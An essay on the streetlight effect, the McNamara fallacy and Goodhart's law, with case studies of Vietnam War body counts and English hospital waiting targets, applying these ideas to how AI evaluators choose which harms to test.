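# The Streetlight Effect and the McNamara Fallacy in Choosing Which AI Harms to Evaluate

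## What the two ideas mean and the question they raise about AI

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the thing is likely to be. The McNamara fallacy is the related error of measuring what is easy to measure, then treating whatever is hard to measure as unimportant or unreal. Since the 1960s and 1970s, writers on social science, history and management have used both ideas to criticize institutions that trusted their figures too much. The same criticism can apply to people who test artificial intelligence (AI) for danger, because some of the harms AI can do leave many records and others have left none.

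### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a street lamp and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is.

Versions of the joke with a drunk go back at least to the 1920s. In *Joke*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, O'Toole (2013) reports a version without a drunk, printed in the American magazine *Boys' Life* in October 1932. In a Persian version, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard, where he can see better.

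It has served social scientists as a warning since at least 1964, when the philosopher Abraham Kaplan told it in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a book on method in the behavioural sciences. Kaplan first aimed it at philosophers of science, who had built tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning. He thought a reconstruction should be judged by whether it helped explain how scientists actually reason, whatever its merits as logic. He also thought "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the effort in behavioural science itself. In 1979 he listed it beside another common failing, which he called the law of the instrument: a small boy who has just got a hammer soon finds that everything around him needs pounding. The two failings easily occur together, since a researcher with one good tool has a reason to look only where it works.

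### Yankelovich and Fischer on counting

Daniel Yankelovich, the founder of a market and opinion research firm, named the McNamara fallacy in a talk about marketing at a conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. He warned against strategies that relied too heavily on numbers, and he named the error after Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, whose reliance on statistics he blamed for defeat in Vietnam. Yankelovich said that business and government had justly celebrated the strengths of McNamara's methods, but he objected to people applying them too literally.

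The magazine *Sales Management* printed a version of the argument a month later, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the key passages. People face a complex problem "full of intangibles" and decide to measure only the parts that are easy to quantify. From there the error grows in four steps:

1. They measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this was fine as far as it went.
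2. They disregard what they cannot easily measure, or give it an arbitrary number. He called this artificial and misleading.
3. They presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. "This is blindness."
4. They say that what is hard to measure does not exist. "This is suicide."

The trouble starts at step two, where the arbitrary number is the easiest part to miss because a guess typed into a spreadsheet looks like a measurement. A person can therefore commit the fallacy while appearing to have left nothing out. The phrase reached a wider public through Charles Handy's book *The Empty Raincoat* (1994), and other professions took it up. Kelleher (2021), in *'McNamara's' and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, complains that a zeal for measuring anything measurable has led dentists to neglect important things that are harder to measure.

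The year before Yankelovich spoke, the historian David Hackett Fischer (1970) had described nearly the same mistake in *Historians' Fallacies*. He called it the quantitative fallacy, the idea that "the facts which count best count most", and quoted Kaplan's drunkard to illustrate it. His examples came from other historians. Jackson Main had studied social class in revolutionary America largely by counting income, property and occupations, and had concluded that class there rested on property rather than inherited status. Fischer thought the method had biased the answer, because a historian can count property fairly easily but can hardly count deference. Richard Merritt had tried to measure the growth of an American identity by counting American and British symbols in seven colonial newspapers from 1735 to 1775. Merritt himself noticed that, by this measure, Hitler's speeches would show a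 sense of community with the Jews, because he mentioned them so often.

Fischer still wanted historians to count everything they could, using the best statistical method available. He also described the reverse mistake, which he called the antinomian fallacy and defined as the belief that the facts easiest to count matter least. He found it in Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s remark that almost all important questions are important precisely because they cannot be answered with numbers. Fischer held that the nature of the problem, not the researcher's tools, should determine which facts are significant. By that rule, missing data is no reason either to ignore a danger or to think it grave.

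### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often mentioned alongside these two ideas, but it describes a different failure. The economist Charles Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. Steele (1999) illustrates this with wedding rings in *What is Goodhart's Law?* Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the link between ring sales and births will break.

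Goodhart's law is often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to any case in which people optimize a metric until further optimization is ineffective or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates these two outcomes into a weak law, under which optimizing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, and a strong law, under which it damages the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how likely that gap is to be very large. Intuitively, if badly wrong scores are common enough, selecting the highest scores will tend to pick out cases where the score is badly wrong.

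Their proof treated the gap as independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same when extreme values of both the goal and the gap are very rare. They also construct an example, with a gap that can be extreme, in which the measure is pushed too far. How much harm a target does therefore depends on the measure, and nobody can infer it from the slogan alone.

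School inspectors looking for bullying would show the streetlight effect if they examined test scores because scores are easy to collect, even though bullying seldom shows in them. They would commit the McNamara fallacy if they then decided that bullying cannot matter much because nobody has a figure for it. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a proxy, which is something people measure in place of what matters. It would apply if the ministry paid teachers according to the scores and teachers drilled pupils for the test until the scores no longer reflected what pupils know. The remedies have little in common. Inspectors could learn about bullying by talking to pupils in the playground, but this would not repair a test that teachers have learned to game, and a test that no teacher can game would still not reveal bullying.

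### When the drunkard is right

Noam Chomsky drew a more forgiving moral from the joke. He said that science also looks under the lamppost because that is where the light is, and that it "has no other choice". This may be a good defence for a drunkard who is unsure where he dropped his key, but not for Kaplan's, who knows he dropped it elsewhere.

Suppose the keys are under the lamp with probability 0.2 and somewhere in the dark with probability 0.8. Ten minutes of searching the right place finds them with probability 0.9 under the lamp but only 0.15 in the dark. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rule that search planners use. For each place, planners multiply the probability that the object is there by the probability that the planned effort would detect it there, and they put the effort where it most increases the total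 chance of success.

| Where he searches | Chance the keys are there | Chance of finding them if they are | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search, under the lamp | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| First search, in the dark | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| After a failed search under the lamp: the lamp again | 0.024 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| After a failed search under the lamp: the dark | 0.976 | 0.15 | 0.146 |

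So he should spend the first ten minutes under the lamp, even though the keys are four times as likely to be in the dark. If he doesn't find them, the odds change. Over a hundred such nights, the keys would be under the lamp on twenty, and he would find them on eighteen of those. He would find nothing on the other eighty-two nights, and the keys would be under the lamp on only two of those. The probability that the keys are under the lamp after a failed search is therefore 2/82, or about 0.024.

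The drunkard should search in the dark next. If every ten minutes of searching there has the same independent chance of success, he should spend two hours in the dark before looking under the lamp again. Good light can justify starting under the lamp, but it is a poor reason to keep searching there. With these detection rates, he should start under the lamp only if the chance that the keys are there exceeds one in seven.

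All this depends on an honest estimate of how likely the failed search was to find its target if the target was there. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing, and later sonar searches went elsewhere. The beacons had probably failed in the crash. After Stone and colleagues drew up probability maps that allowed for this, searchers found the wreck within a week, in April 2011, in an area the ships had already covered. Welsh (2014) observes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that they would not have found it if they had ruled out that area as already searched.

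The calculation so far ignores stakes, because the keys are worth the same wherever they lie. When the two places may hide different things, the searcher has to multiply each chance of success by the value of what he would find. In the example, he should search the dark first if the thing hidden there is worth more than one and a half times as much as the thing under the lamp, since 0.12 times 1.5 is 0.18. The keys can also be in only one place, so failing to find them under the lamp makes the dark more likely, whereas two harms can both be real, or neither, and a thorough study of one may not change the probability of the other.

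### AI evaluators and the charge against them

AI evaluators are people who test AI models for danger. Some work for the company that built the model, some for government institutes and some for independent groups. Others write benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

Evaluators can use records of past harm, such as complaints to the police, losses that banks report, or accounts that a developer has closed for misuse. They can also run capability tests, which examine what a model can do, or help a person do, without waiting for harm to occur. A tester might ask a model to write phishing emails, which trick readers into handing over passwords or money, and then judge how convincing the emails are. Or the tester might give half of a group of volunteers the model and the other half only an internet search engine, then set everyone the same task. The difference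 between the two groups' results is the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already had.

A capability test lets testers search where there are no records, but it usually relies on a proxy. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon cannot let volunteers make one, so they may have to use the volunteers' scores on a quiz about the subject. Good scores may overstate what the volunteers could do in a laboratory, while poor scores may show only that the quiz was badly designed. Poor scores would then be weak evidence of safety, much as silence from the beacons was weak evidence of where the aircraft lay.

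Two kinds of harm raise different problems of evidence. Amplified harms existed before AI, and AI makes them cheaper, more frequent or more effective. For example, criminals sent phishing emails long before a model could write them. Novel harms are those that a given actor could not have caused, at that scale or at that cost, without advanced AI. The developer OpenAI calls them "net new". "Novel" refers to the actor's new ability, so the weapon itself need not be new. Biological weapons are old, but an untrained person who made one with a model's help would have done something that was previously out of reach. Some cases have features of both kinds. Fraud is ancient, for instance, but a lone swindler could not have held a million tailored conversations at once without AI.

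Harms that AI amplifies, such as fraud, tend to come with data, though the record is patchy. Victims complain, banks add up their losses, and an analyst can compare the years before a new model with the years after. A catastrophe that AI makes possible for the first time has no past cases from which to estimate a rate, so an evaluator can rely only on capability tests, expert judgement and argument.

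Both ideas can therefore be used to criticize how evaluators choose which AI harms to test. If evaluators give fraud and phishing priority because the data are good, and set weapons scenarios aside as speculative because there are no data, their choice is an example of the streetlight effect. If they also take the lack of data as a sign that the danger is small, they have reached Yankelovich's third step. On this view, a harm's priority should depend on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much testing could reveal about it. A long record of past cases is at most evidence on those points.

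Evaluators who put fraud first can defend that choice. Fraud is hurting people now, and it may well be sensible to start searching where searching works. A guessed probability of a weapons attack may be the kind of arbitrary number that Yankelovich objected to in step two of the McNamara fallacy, and anyone who ranks the attack first because it can't be measured commits Fischer's antinomian fallacy. Whether evaluators actually favour fraud is a separate question. Leading AI developers test for weapons and leave ordinary fraud out of their most serious risk categories.

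## Body counts in the Vietnam War

The Vietnam War is still the usual example of the McNamara fallacy. In the familiar version, American officials counted enemy dead because bodies were easy to count, ignored village politics because they could not count it, and lost the war. Much of this is right, but the US command also collected many other figures, and Pentagon analysts used the military's own data to make some of the sharpest criticisms of the command's strategy.

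### Why the army counted the dead

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army tried to measure its progress in Vietnam, begins by contrasting that war with the Normandy campaign in the summer of 1944. Allied commanders in Normandy could follow their advance on a map and knew how many troops were ashore and which towns they held. The American troops who arrived in South Vietnam in 1965 had no front line to push forward. They were defending a government against the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents with deep roots in the villages, and against regular units of the North Vietnamese army. If they cleared a valley and left, the Viet Cong would come back.

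General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968, compared the guerrillas and their political organizers to termites eating the foundations of a house. He called the larger enemy units "bully boys" waiting nearby with crowbars. He wanted American troops to keep these units away while the South Vietnamese dealt with the guerrillas and organizers. This second job, called pacification, meant bringing villages under the government's protection and control. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave Westmoreland six goals for the year. Most concerned roads, enemy bases and the safety of the population. The goal Westmoreland put first was to be removing enemy troops, by the end of the year, as fast as the enemy could field new ones.

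The theory behind this goal was that the enemy's army would grow as long as it replaced more fighters than it lost, however many died. Planners called the point at which losses overtook replacements the crossover point. Past it, the army would shrink, and its leaders would eventually have to negotiate or stop fighting. As Westmoreland's intelligence chief put it, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted." But applying the theory also required a good estimate of replacements, and the theory assumed that the enemy could not control how many men he lost.

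Daddis thinks the body count made sense for battles against North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands but was little use for judging whether a village in the Mekong Delta was freeing itself from the insurgents. In early 1966 the 1st Cavalry Division fought for 41 days on the coastal plain of Binh Dinh province and reported 1,342 enemy dead. One of its brigades claimed forty enemy dead for every American lost. The fighting also destroyed fifteen hamlets. Nobody had troops to spare for pacification afterwards, and the Viet Cong returned when the division left.

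### How soldiers made the count and what they gained by it

In 1966 the command defined a confirmed kill as a body that someone had counted. Only males of fighting age and others known to have carried arms qualified. Units could not report probable kills, and observers in aircraft had to meet the same standard as troops on the ground.

Counting was looser in practice. Soldiers rarely marked corpses, so two patrols could count the same one. Shells and napalm left remains that nobody could sort, and officers sometimes accepted a canteen in place of a body. Headquarters also wanted figures quickly. After a nine-day siege of a Special Forces camp in late 1965, Major Charles Beckwith refused to give a number because his men had not yet left the camp. By the time he reported forty enemy casualties, officials in Saigon had announced a figure five times as large.

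The rules allowed civilians into the count, because an unarmed farmer of fighting age fitted the definition. Many soldiers went beyond the definition and followed a rule of thumb that Philip Caputo, a marine lieutenant, recalled as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, gives the figures for Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 civilians had died. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, received a promotion and a larger command.

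The 25th Infantry Division ran a "Best of the Pack" contest among its platoons. A platoon earned ten points for each "possible body count", a hundred for a captured heavy weapon and two hundred for a radio. It lost five hundred for each of its own men killed, so fifty possible enemy dead offset one American death in the scoring.

Short field commands gave officers another reason to want high counts. Six months or a year was too short to show much progress in a village, but an aggressive commander could raise his body count in weeks. McNamara also complained to one division in October 1966 that its count was lower than another's. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), an obituary, recounts a conversation Kinnard overheard in Vietnam, in which a brigade commander told a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that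 brigade commanders were not, implying that the commander could be replaced.

All this is an example of Goodhart's law, since officers supplied the numbers their superiors judged them by. Pentagon analysts saw the problem. Nobody suffered for overstating enemy losses, but a low figure led to questions about why so many Americans had died for so little.

### Kinnard's survey and the size of the error

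Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official who taught at the US Army War College, describes a survey that Kinnard conducted after becoming a political scientist. In 1974 Kinnard sent sixty questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Of the approximately 64% who replied, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American or allied death, a "misleading device to estimate progress". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reprints one general's comment that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts.

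The survey is good evidence that inflation was common, but people often overstate its findings. Kinnard himself told *The Washington Post* that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the answer they chose. That 61% is a share of the replies, and it represents about 68 generals, or about two in five of those he asked. Some may have found it comfortable to blame a statistic after the American withdrawal, but these men had passed the figures up the chain of command, so the admission reflected badly on them too.

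Estimates of the error in the body counts vary. The Pentagon's analysts put enemy deaths 29% below the command's figure for 1966 and 34% below it for 1967. Westmoreland thought the counts were, if anything, too low. Askonas largely sides with him and puts the overall error at no more than 15 or 20%, partly because many of the reported deaths came from bombing and artillery, which he thinks officers estimated more carefully.

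Vietnam's own figures do not settle whether the US body counts were accurate. Its defence ministry reports about 849,000 military dead from 1955 to 1975, roughly a third of them outside combat, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers remain missing. The US counted about 951,000 enemy killed from 1965 to 1974, a different period and a different category of deaths. Soldiers also counted civilians as fighters and missed dead fighters whose comrades had carried them away. These errors may have cancelled out, so the total could be nearly right even though many of its entries were wrong.

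### The dispute over enemy strength

To measure attrition, the command needed to know the enemy's total strength as well as its losses, so even a perfect body count would have supplied only half of the calculation. In August 1966 the command estimated that it faced 282,000 enemy troops, 52,000 more than in January, despite months of large operations. Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), concluded from captured documents and records of defectors that the Viet Cong were probably at least twice as numerous as the official figures implied.

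Everyone counted regular soldiers, but much of the quarrel was over part-time village militias and political organizers, whom the command wanted to leave out and Adams wanted to include. The choice mattered a great deal for the crossover point. If soldiers reported dead militiamen as enemy killed while intelligence officers left living ones out of the enemy's strength, the enemy would look closer to exhaustion than it was.

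The intelligence agencies adopted the command's lower numbers in their joint estimate of 1967. They raised their estimates after the Tet Offensive of January 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. Adams believed that officers had held the numbers down for political reasons. After CBS broadcast a similar accusation in 1982, Westmoreland sued for $120 million, but he dropped the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict. Whether or not officers had manipulated the numbers, analysts disagreed by a factor of two about the size of the communist forces, so they could not know when those forces would run out of men.

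### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Some officers had better ideas about what to look for. At a 1966 symposium held by RAND, a research organization that worked closely with the Pentagon, Major Robert Osborn suggested watching whether villagers warned troops coming down a mined road. A warning would mean the government was succeeding there, and silence would mean it was failing.

The command's largest attempt to measure such things was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967. Each month, American district advisers graded about 12,000 hamlets from A to E on eighteen points. Half concerned security, such as recent guerrilla activity, and half government and living conditions, such as schools and health care. Hamlets under Viet Cong control got a V. Computers in Saigon averaged the marks and calculated the share of the population living in "relatively secure" places.

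The scores had obvious weaknesses. An adviser might be responsible for dozens of hamlets, speak little Vietnamese and depend on local officials for information. He was also partly grading his own work. Because the scores were averages, a new school could offset the presence of an insurgent network. At the end of 1967, weeks before the Tet Offensive, officials were saying that 67% of the population was relatively secure.

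A 1970 revision dealt with some of this. Advisers now answered factual questions about a hamlet, and a computer graded it using weights that the designers kept from them, which made it harder to aim for a particular score. In 2018, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin showed that the revised system held enough information to estimate the effect of bombing. The computer had rounded its scores, so two almost identical hamlets could get different grades, and the one that rounded down was more likely to be bombed. By comparing such hamlets, they found that bombing had increased Viet Cong activity.

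The hamlet scores were somewhat useful for comparing places and tracking changes, but poor for predicting who would win. By the early 1970s the system rated more than 90% of the population as relatively secure. In 1975 the North Vietnamese army conquered South Vietnam with tanks and artillery, a threat the scores were not designed to measure.

The system is also evidence that the army counted more than bodies. Askonas says the command received more than 180 different measures. A briefing in November 1966 reported 40,660 rounds of naval gunfire and 167 million leaflets. Daddis accepts that body counts dominated reports in 1966, but he thinks the deeper failure was that officers collected far more data than anyone analysed and never agreed on a strategy that would have let them judge which numbers mattered.

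### The analysts who argued against attrition

Alain Enthoven headed the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, the center of McNamara's quantitative method, and used that method to attack the assumption on which attrition depended. In a memo of 4 May 1967, reproduced in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, he told McNamara that the enemy could refuse to fight at will and that the command had ignored this when asking for more troops.

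McNamara's analysts sorted detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, by how the fighting began. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the results.

| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked US troops as they landed | 7 | 13% |
| Enemy attacked a US defensive position | 17 | 30% |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving US unit | 13 | 23% |
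| US unit met a dug-in enemy, largely by surprise | 7 | 13% |
| US unit attacked a dug-in enemy it knew about | 3 | 5% |
| US unit ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 9% |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 | 7% |

The enemy attacked first in 37 of the 56 fights and chose to stand and fight in 47. The sample was small, and some of the accounts came from the military writer S.L.A. Marshall. Historians have since disputed his research on the Second World War. But an Army study of different battles found that the enemy started 88% of them.

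If the enemy could choose when to fight, they could also roughly control how many men they lost, and sending more Americans would not change that. Enthoven's office worked through the numbers in April 1967. US intelligence agencies and the command agreed that the enemy could replace about 3,265 losses a week indefinitely. At the high loss rates of early 1967, the force already planned would inflict 3,188 a week. Adding about 200,000 troops would raise this to 3,696, which exceeded what the enemy could replace by 431 a week, or about 22,400 a year. The command had put the enemy army at 282,000, so eliminating it would take more than ten years, even if the enemy kept taking losses at that rate. At the average loss rate of 1966, the larger force would inflict only about 2,460 losses a week and would never reach the crossover point.

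The office examined the question again in September 1968, using monthly data from January 1966 to June 1968. Enemy deaths correlated closely with the number of enemy attacks (0.91) but barely with the number of large allied operations (0.07). They rose moderately with the number of days that allied battalions spent in the field.

The Army staff objected that the comparison was unfair because an enemy attack always involves fighting, whereas a large operation may find no enemy, so attacks were bound to track deaths more closely. They also argued that an enemy who used his freedom to avoid battle was hardly dominating the fighting. The first objection is sound, and the extreme months of the Tet Offensive probably also strengthened the correlation between attacks and deaths. The second is irrelevant to a war of attrition, because an enemy who can avoid battle can avoid running out of men.

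Enthoven recommended no further increase in troops. The Pentagon's historians titled their account of the eventual decision "Slightly More of the Same". Westmoreland got some of the troops he had asked for, and the strategy did not change.

### Lansdale's "x-factor" and McNamara's doubts

According to a well-known story, in early 1962 McNamara showed Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general and counterinsurgency expert, a list of measures for tracking the war. Lansdale told him to add an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it and remarked sarcastically that he could not measure it.

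Writers usually take this version from *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008), a memoir by Rufus Phillips, who had worked for Lansdale. The book appeared 46 years after the event and describes a conversation between two other men, so it is weak evidence of what McNamara said or whether he used an eraser, though it is decent evidence of how Lansdale's circle remembered him. Lansdale, who worked at the US embassy in Saigon in 1966, had already made the complaint in the 1970s, when he said that a "bookkeeper's mentality" there had drawn attention away from pacification.

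Records from the time show a less confident McNamara. On 18 December 1965, President Lyndon Johnson asked him whether victory was uncertain no matter what the military did. "That's right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic." He also assessed the things he is supposed to have thought unreal. *Actions Recommended for Vietnam* (McNamara, 1966), a secret memo to Johnson, reported that enemy morale showed no sign of breaking, that the enemy could more than replace its losses, and that pacification had if anything gone backwards.

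McNamara does not seem to have reached Yankelovich's last step, where people deny that the unmeasured thing exists. He knew that the villages mattered and that the war there was going badly, but for too long he kept supporting a strategy he doubted. *McNamara in Crisis*, a chapter in Aurélie Basha i Novosejt's 2019 study of his Vietnam policy, describes him questioning the strategy openly from 1966 after a long period of holding back, and taking over a peace initiative in 1967. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara attributed the body count to Westmoreland's wish to reach the crossover point. This explanation is a little too convenient, since McNamara had endorsed that goal at Honolulu and kept pressing commanders for results.

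### What changed in later wars

American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War declined to publish body counts, and in 2002 General Tommy Franks said of Afghanistan, "We don't do body counts." This policy removed one bad incentive, but commanders still didn't know how to tell whether they were winning. In a review of the book version of *No Sure Victory*, the military historian Conrad Crane (2012) writes that the team drafting a new counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 found choosing measures of effectiveness its hardest task. Daddis began his research to help inform operations in Iraq.

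Ben Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War*, a 2012 RAND study, compared assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan. It argued against combining local figures into national scores because the same number can mean opposite things in different places. A fall in attacks may mean that the government has secured a district, or that the insurgents control it so fully that they have nobody left to fight. Connable wanted commanders at each level to write an account of their own area, explaining what the data meant there, and to pass those accounts up intact.

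There is little sign that such advice changed practice much. In early 2013 the NATO command in Afghanistan admitted that it had reported a 7% fall in Taliban attacks for 2012 in error and that attacks had not fallen. It then stopped publishing the figure. Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who advised on counterinsurgency there in 2013 and 2014, later told government interviewers that staff had altered every data point to present the best possible picture. The command also assessed who controlled each district, much as the hamlet system had done, but stopped around the end of 2018, saying that the assessments were of little use for decisions. The last results gave the Afghan government, which fell in August 2021, control or influence over slightly more than half of the districts.

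Written accounts would not necessarily have been more reliable than body counts. An officer with a one-year command had as much reason to write an optimistic account as to report an optimistic number, and the account would have been harder to check. Analysts in the Systems Analysis office had less of this incentive because they did not command the units whose results they studied.

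## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Patients want doctors to see them quickly, so the waiting times that British ministers targeted in English hospitals in the early 2000s were closer to what mattered than a count of enemy dead. This makes the targets a harder case for critics of measurement. Waits fell sharply, and there is good evidence that the best-known target saved lives. But some staff falsified times, and at one hospital patients went without help to eat or drink while the board concentrated on targets and money.

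### The targets and the penalties

The National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care that is mostly free to patients. In 2000 Tony Blair's government promised to cut the service's notoriously long waits. The most famous of the new targets gave accident and emergency (A&E) departments four hours from a patient's arrival to admit, transfer or discharge them. It took full effect in 2004, when departments had to meet the limit for 98% of patients, and ministers lowered that share to 95% in 2010. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. That target dated from 1996, but managers had faced few consequences for missing it.

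From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals or an ambulance service. The rating was based on about fifty kinds of target, and a few key ones counted most. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the system "targets and terror". Managers of low-scoring trusts risked public shame and dismissal, while high-scoring trusts earned more freedom from oversight.

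Fines were introduced later, and by 2011–12 a hospital that missed the 95% level in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, according to Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. Hospitals received an average of only $140 per A&E patient.

### What improved, and by how much

The share of A&E patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though attendance had risen. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached 40% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. By the end of 2002–03, the first year in which the target counted towards trusts' star ratings, the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

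The best evidence that the ratings shortened waits comes from comparing England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003 hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The four countries differed in other ways, but waits in the other three had not generally improved while England's were falling.

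In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. People may misjudge how long they waited, but 19 percentage points is a large gap to attribute to memory. The survey figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier, so waits had also improved by patients' own accounts.

### How staff met the targets

If ambulance crews record their times honestly, a chart of response times should slope down smoothly past the eight-minute mark. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some of their times. In the altered records, responses clustered at eight minutes and were missing just after it. Trusts also had wide discretion over which calls they classed as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%.

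To meet the four-hour target, some A&E departments kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them in time, which left those ambulances unable to answer other calls. Another rule gave hospitals twelve hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance.

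In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, the eye department of a large hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The figures were accurate, and new patients did see a doctor sooner. Over two years, the cancellations and delays caused at least 25 existing patients to lose their sight.

These examples involve two different failures. The altered response times are an instance of Goodhart's law, because pressure to meet the target made the measure unreliable, and a good auditor could have detected the changes. The eye department's waiting times, however, were accurate, so an audit of them would have found no errors.

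In the investigations that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed a target. At the low end, auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of the 41 trusts they spot-checked. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine because nobody audited the figures systematically, and they suspected that ministers preferred not to know.

They also borrowed a distinction between "dials" and "tin openers". A dial, such as a waiting time, gives a fairly reliable reading. A tin opener, such as a hospital's death rate, can only show that the hospital should be investigated. Much of clinical care had neither kind of measure, and the star ratings gave little information about it. A 2004 study found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

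### Mid Staffordshire

Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, became the best-known example of a hospital neglecting patients while pursuing its targets. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran it. His second report, published in February 2013, covered 2005 to 2009. Nurses had left patients in soiled sheets and put food and drink out of their reach. Receptionists with no clinical training had made the first assessment of patients arriving at A&E.

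The trust wanted to become a foundation trust, a status that brought more independence and required sound finances. In 2006–07 it set out to save £10 million and cut more than 150 posts, although it was already short of nurses. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, reported that A&E doctors had left seriously ill patients so that they could treat people with minor conditions who had waited nearly four hours. Helene Donnelly, a nurse there, told Francis that senior nurses had pressed staff to falsify waiting times. The nursing regulator later struck off two of the department's sisters for doing so.

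Francis put most of the blame on the trust's board, which had not listened to patients or staff. He concluded that it had pursued access targets, financial balance and foundation status "at the cost of delivering acceptable standards of care". Every hospital in England faced the same targets, and very few failed this badly, so the targets alone cannot explain what happened, though they did help determine what a weak board neglected.

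Some statistics also pointed to the problems that people on the wards could see. The trust won foundation status in February 2008, and the Healthcare Commission opened its investigation the next month, partly because of unusually high recorded death rates, which managers had attributed to record-keeping errors. Relatives of patients who had died were also campaigning at the time, and surveys of patients and staff had shown dissatisfaction for years. Newspapers later reported 400 to 1,200 unnecessary deaths. That range came from comparing actual deaths with the number predicted by a statistical model, and Francis warned that it was unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from it.

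### A worker with two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had already explained why rewarding one task can harm performance on another. They began by asking why most employees get a fixed wage if people work harder when paid for results. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

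In the model, the worker's effort is interchangeable, meaning that only the total tires her and she does not care how she divides it. She is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as her employer asks. The employer can measure only one of her tasks, and the whole job is worthless if she neglects the other entirely. Suppose the employer now pays a bonus *a* for each hour of measured work. If she spends *m* hours on that and *u* hours on the unmeasured task, she will try to maximize

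*a* × *m* − *C*(*m* + *u*),

where *C* is the cost to her of the total effort. Moving an hour from *u* to *m* earns her *a* and costs her nothing, so she moves every hour. This happens however small the bonus is. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the measure is accurate and the worker does not mind an uncertain income.

A hypothetical nurse is happy to work eight hours a day. The strain of working *T* hours is (*T* − 8)², in the same units as her bonus. Her measured task is moving patients through within four hours, and her unmeasured task is feeding and washing them. The value of her day is the hours she spends on the first task multiplied by the hours she spends on the second. With a bonus of 4 an hour, she works ten hours, the point at which the strain is rising by 4 an hour.

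| Pay | Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Value of care | Cost of extra effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Bonus for the measured task | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
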